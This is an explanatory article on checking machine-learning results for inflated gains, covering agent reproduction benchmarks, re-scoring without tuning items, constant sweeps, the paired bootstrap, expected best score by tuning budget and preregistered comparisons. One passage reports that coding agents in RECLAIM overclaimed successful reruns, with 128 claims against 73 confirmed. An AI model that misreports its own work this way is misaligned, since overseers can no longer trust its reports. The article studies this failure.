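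Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the strongest agents available would probably do better. They report that recent agents have nearly solved CORE-Bench, an older benchmark that asks agents to rerun code known to work. Recent results are harder to find for rebuilding papers without their code. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) gives 21% as the best score from early 2025 on PaperBench, which tests this, and found no later score. On a matched subset, the agent scored 27% and a human baseline 41%. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) introduces an agent trained on 310 tasks, each to reproduce a figure from a paper. Human experts rated it above Claude and Codex, but only on attempts where an automatic judge had already ranked it higher, so their ratings are stronger evidence that the judge is reliable than that the agent is better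 in general.

Agents are unreliable judges of their own reruns. In RECLAIM, they claimed success 128 times, but the grader confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes and had 10, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and had 27. The cause of a failed rerun can also be unclear. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment and still missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human rerun for comparison, so they can't tell whether the agent, the random seed, the hardware or the paper was at fault. For seven papers, the released files gave a different setting from the paper.

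The largest reproduction effort so far covered papers from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. The organisers offered $4,000 in computing credits for the best reproductions, according to their page, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants with coding agents examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. They fully reproduced 266 papers (12%) and disputed or refuted at least one claim in 23%. One confirmed problem was a score distorted by padding tokens, the filler that brings texts to equal length. But independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some refutations turned out to be wrong, so 23% is not an error rate for the conference.

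Rerunning the same code on the same test set reveals the least about selection. If authors picked the best of 20 settings by test score, an agent that uses those settings will get the inflated score again and count it as a success. RECLAIM also requires only one number from the new method and does not test the baseline. To find an inflated gain, researchers have to change the experiment by training with new seeds, using other data or tuning the baseline as hard as the new method. But people who rerun a rival's method may tune it too little, as RelArena's team suspected it had done with RelGNN.

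Records of the original experiments can fill part of this gap. *Position* (2026) proposes that conferences ask authors to submit the logs that their software already produces, including learning curves, for every experiment behind a claim. This takes authors little work, and a log could show, for example, that they stopped training at the highest test score. The proposal covers only experiments that support claims in the paper, and logs of ablations (runs with one part of a method removed) are optional. Settings that the authors tried and dropped would still go unreported.

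### Re-scoring without the tuning items, and sweeping constants

Authors who tuned on part of the test data can remove those items and recalculate the score before sharing the paper. This takes a few lines of code if they saved the result for each item.

Popa, Zhang and Dimitriadis (2026), in *SEE*, checked whether tuning had inflated the gains from a method that helps vision-language models answer questions about images. When the model's answer is uncertain, their program prompts it to pick regions of the image, enlarges them and combines the separate answers by vote. They chose the number of regions, the margin around them and the size of the enlarged picture using 60 questions from each of four benchmarks. They then recalculated the gains without those questions, for four sizes of model. None of the 16 gains moved by more than 1.2 points. Nine rose, five fell and two stayed the same. Most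 should have fallen if tuning had inflated them.

Removing items makes the remaining scores noisier. One of the benchmarks, V*Bench, has only 191 questions, so the check used up almost a third of it. For the second-smallest model, the gain there went from 5.8 points to 4.6 and was no longer significant at the 5% level. The check also says nothing about choices that involved all the questions. Popa and colleagues compared voting rules and set the confidence threshold, above which the program keeps the first answer, on the full benchmarks. No untouched questions were left on which to re-score those choices. (SIREN, the reporting procedure for prompt search, avoids this by keeping separate questions for the final estimate.)

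Authors can sweep each tuning constant, running the method with a range of values and reporting every result. If the scores barely change, picking the best value adds almost nothing to the claimed gain. In SEE, changing the threshold between 0.9 and 0.99 moved the average score by at most 0.1 points. The voting rule mattered more, since giving the three enlarged regions one shared vote instead of one each lowered the average from 84.4 to 81.9. That 2.5-point gap is more than twice the method's lead over its closest rival on the same model. Much of the gap may be real, but the sweep can't show how much because SEE used the same questions to choose the rule and to score it.

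A sweep takes one full run per value, which requires little compute for a method like SEE that needs no training, but a lot for a constant that affects training. Authors choose the range of values. They usually vary one constant at a time, so they can miss combinations, and they seldom sweep the baseline's constants.

Repeating training with new seeds is a similar check. *LILAC* trained its speech codec five times, on a shorter schedule than the final version, and the UTMOS score on a standard speech collection had a standard deviation of 0.021 across runs. The final codec scored 0.004 below the second-place codec on that collection, a gap too small to separate the two by this measure.

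### Scores for each item and the paired bootstrap

Two methods tested on the same items usually succeed and fail on many of the same ones. Comparing the methods item by item removes the effect of items that are easy or hard for both, but it requires each method's result on every item, not just the two averages.

Take the bird paper's test set of 1,000 recordings, on which the plain network scored 80.0% and the filtered one 80.8%. Suppose 20 recordings are right only with the filter and 12 only without it, and the two networks agree on the other 968. The paired bootstrap then works as follows:

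1. Give each recording +1 if only the filtered network is right, −1 if only the plain one is, and 0 if they agree. The average is 8 in 1,000, or 0.8 points.
2. Draw 1,000 recordings at random from the 1,000, with repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Calculate the average again. One draw might include 24 of the +1 recordings and 11 of the −1 recordings, for a gain of 1.3 points, and the next might include 16 and 15, for a gain of 0.1.
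3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results. The middle 95% form the confidence interval.

Here the interval runs from about −0.3 to +1.9 points, and about 9% of the draws show no gain or a loss, so the gain could easily be luck. Without the per-recording results, a reader would have to treat the two scores as independent, and the interval would be wider, from −2.7 to +4.3 points.

A 95% confidence interval for the gain, calculated across the test recordings, takes seconds to compute on a laptop. It shows whether the gain would survive a different sample of similar recordings, which matters most on small test sets. It doesn't correct for selection, because it is calculated only for the version the researchers kept. Suppose they add a useless filter to a network, try 20 combinations of settings and keep the best. If the 20 comparisons were independent, the whole interval would lie above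 zero about two times in five, instead of the intended one time in 40. The true rate would be lower because all 20 share one run of the plain network, but it would still be far too high. The interval also doesn't reveal a weak baseline, because a plain network that needs a better learning rate will lose consistently.

The method can show how much a claim depends on the choice of datasets if authors apply it to every dataset. Popa and colleagues compared SEE with a rival, self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer. On the three benchmarks about small objects, SEE led by 2.3 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 3.2. On a benchmark of text-heavy graphics, it trailed by 5.1 points. Over all four, it led by 0.4 points, with an interval that included zero. A paper that reported only the first three benchmarks would have shown a clear win over every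 rival.

### The expected best score for each tuning budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Show Your Work* that authors report how good a method is likely to be after one try, two tries and so on, instead of printing only its best score. Authors can calculate this from the random search they have already run. Sort the $B$ validation scores from lowest, $v_1$, to highest, $v_B$. The expected best of $n$ tries is

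$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right].$$

The term in square brackets is the probability that $v_i$ is the highest of $n$ scores drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from the $B$ results. Suppose a baseline scored 70, 74, 76 and 80 in four tries, and a new method scored 76, 77, 77 and 78.

| Tries allowed | Baseline, expected best | New method, expected best |
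|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0 | 77.0 |
| 2 | 77.0 | 77.4 |
| 3 | 78.0 | 77.6 |
| 4 | 78.6 | 77.7 |

The new method is better for someone with time for only one or two tries, and the baseline is better for anyone with more. A paper that compared the best of four tries for its own method with a typical single try for the baseline would report a gain of three points. Dodge and colleagues found a similar reversal in a real comparison of programs that judge the sentiment of a sentence. Logistic regression was ahead for up to ten tries, and a neural network was ahead after that.

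This is the author's best check against a weak baseline, and it needs no extra computing if the authors already ran a search for both methods. The curve depends on the range of values searched, though, and authors can narrow that range for their own method through earlier trials that don't appear on the curve. If the scores come from the test set instead of a validation set, the whole curve is too high.

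### Comparisons declared in advance

Authors can also write down which comparisons they will make, and how they will analyse them, before they collect any data. *LILAC* did this for a listening test in which 40 people rated nine speech clips. It declared four comparisons, one with each rival codec, and reported all four.

| Rival codec | Rival's bitrate (LILAC uses 0.75 kbps) | LILAC's score minus the rival's | 95% interval |
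|---|---|---|---|
| DualCodec | 1.23 kbps | −23.4 | −32.2 to −15.6 |
| SNAC | 0.98 kbps | −8.5 | −14.3 to −2.7 |
| WavTokenizer | 0.90 kbps | −8.2 | −21.8 to +5.0 |
| FocalCodec | 0.65 kbps | +2.9 | −3.3 to +9.0 |

LILAC lost to three rivals, all of which use more bits, and its lead over the fourth was not significant. A team that had not declared its analysis in advance could have printed only the last row. The results for WavTokenizer also conflict, because the interval includes zero but the declared significance test gives a probability of about one in a million that so large a difference would arise by chance. The team printed both results and explained that the two calculations work differently. A team free to choose its analysis afterwards could have reported only the more convenient result.

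Declaring comparisons in advance takes only the time needed to write the plan. It limits the choice of datasets, metrics and rivals after the results are in, but authors can still choose easy rivals or suitable clips beforehand. Some choices may also rest on a pilot, although the *LILAC* team excluded all ratings from before the formal test. Nine clips is also a small sample. When Mack and colleagues scored weak and middling codecs automatically, the averages still shifted noticeably between ten files and 20 or 30. A plan is most convincing in a public registry that records the date, because otherwise readers have to take the authors' word for the order of events.

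### Which check works on which route

"Partly" in the table means that the check works only under conditions the authors or the people checking may not meet.

| Check | Settings or seeds picked by test score | Favourable datasets | Under-tuned baseline | Flattering scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test rebuilt after publication | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Blind challenge | Yes | Yes | Yes, among entrants | Yes |
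| Rerun with the authors' code and settings | No | No | No | Partly |
| Reimplementation with new seeds and a retuned baseline | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Re-scoring without the tuning items | Yes, for choices made on those items | No | No | No |
| Sweep of each constant | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Per-item scores with paired bootstrap | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Expected best score by budget | Partly | No | Yes | No |
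| Comparisons declared in advance | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |

A scoring rule is easiest to check when the raw output is public. Anyone can then apply another rule to that output, as LIC-Audit did for image codecs.

### Checking one paper, cheapest first

Popa and colleagues' paper on SEE is good to practise on because its appendix discloses more than most. A reader can go through it in this order:

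1. Find out which data the authors used to choose their settings. This takes a few minutes, and in SEE's case the answer is partly the test questions themselves.
2. Compare the gain with the size of the test set. On V*Bench, SEE gained 4.2 points with the second-largest model, which is eight questions out of 191. The reported probability of chance is 3.9%, but this is one of 16 such comparisons, so it is weak evidence on its own. The gains on the two benchmarks with 800 questions each are much safer.
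3. See which datasets the headline covers, and look for an average over all of them.
4. Read how the authors ran the baselines. Popa and colleagues ran every rival on the same models with the same scoring, which rules out copied scores. But they used the rivals' published settings and tuned nothing. One rival, HiDe, reads a particular layer of the network, and in four of the five models that layer was of an unsuitable type, so they used the next one. HiDe trailed SEE by 8.0 points on one of these models and led it by 3.9 on a larger one. A reader can't tell whether tuning would have helped it.
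5. If the results for each item are public, run a paired bootstrap.
6. Have an agent rerun the smallest experiment that supports the claim, for about the price of a RECLAIM run, and check its logs instead of trusting its verdict. A second run with new random choices shows how much the gain varies. Popa and colleagues ran SEE four times on one model and used the two lowest-scoring runs for their tables, so luck in the runs did not flatter those results.
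7. Tune the strongest baseline with as many tries as the new method had. This can take hours or weeks of computing, depending on whether the methods need training.
8. Collect new test data. For SEE, that would mean new photographs and new questions. Popa and colleagues write that a test set "untouched by every choice" would settle how much their voting rule and threshold matter.
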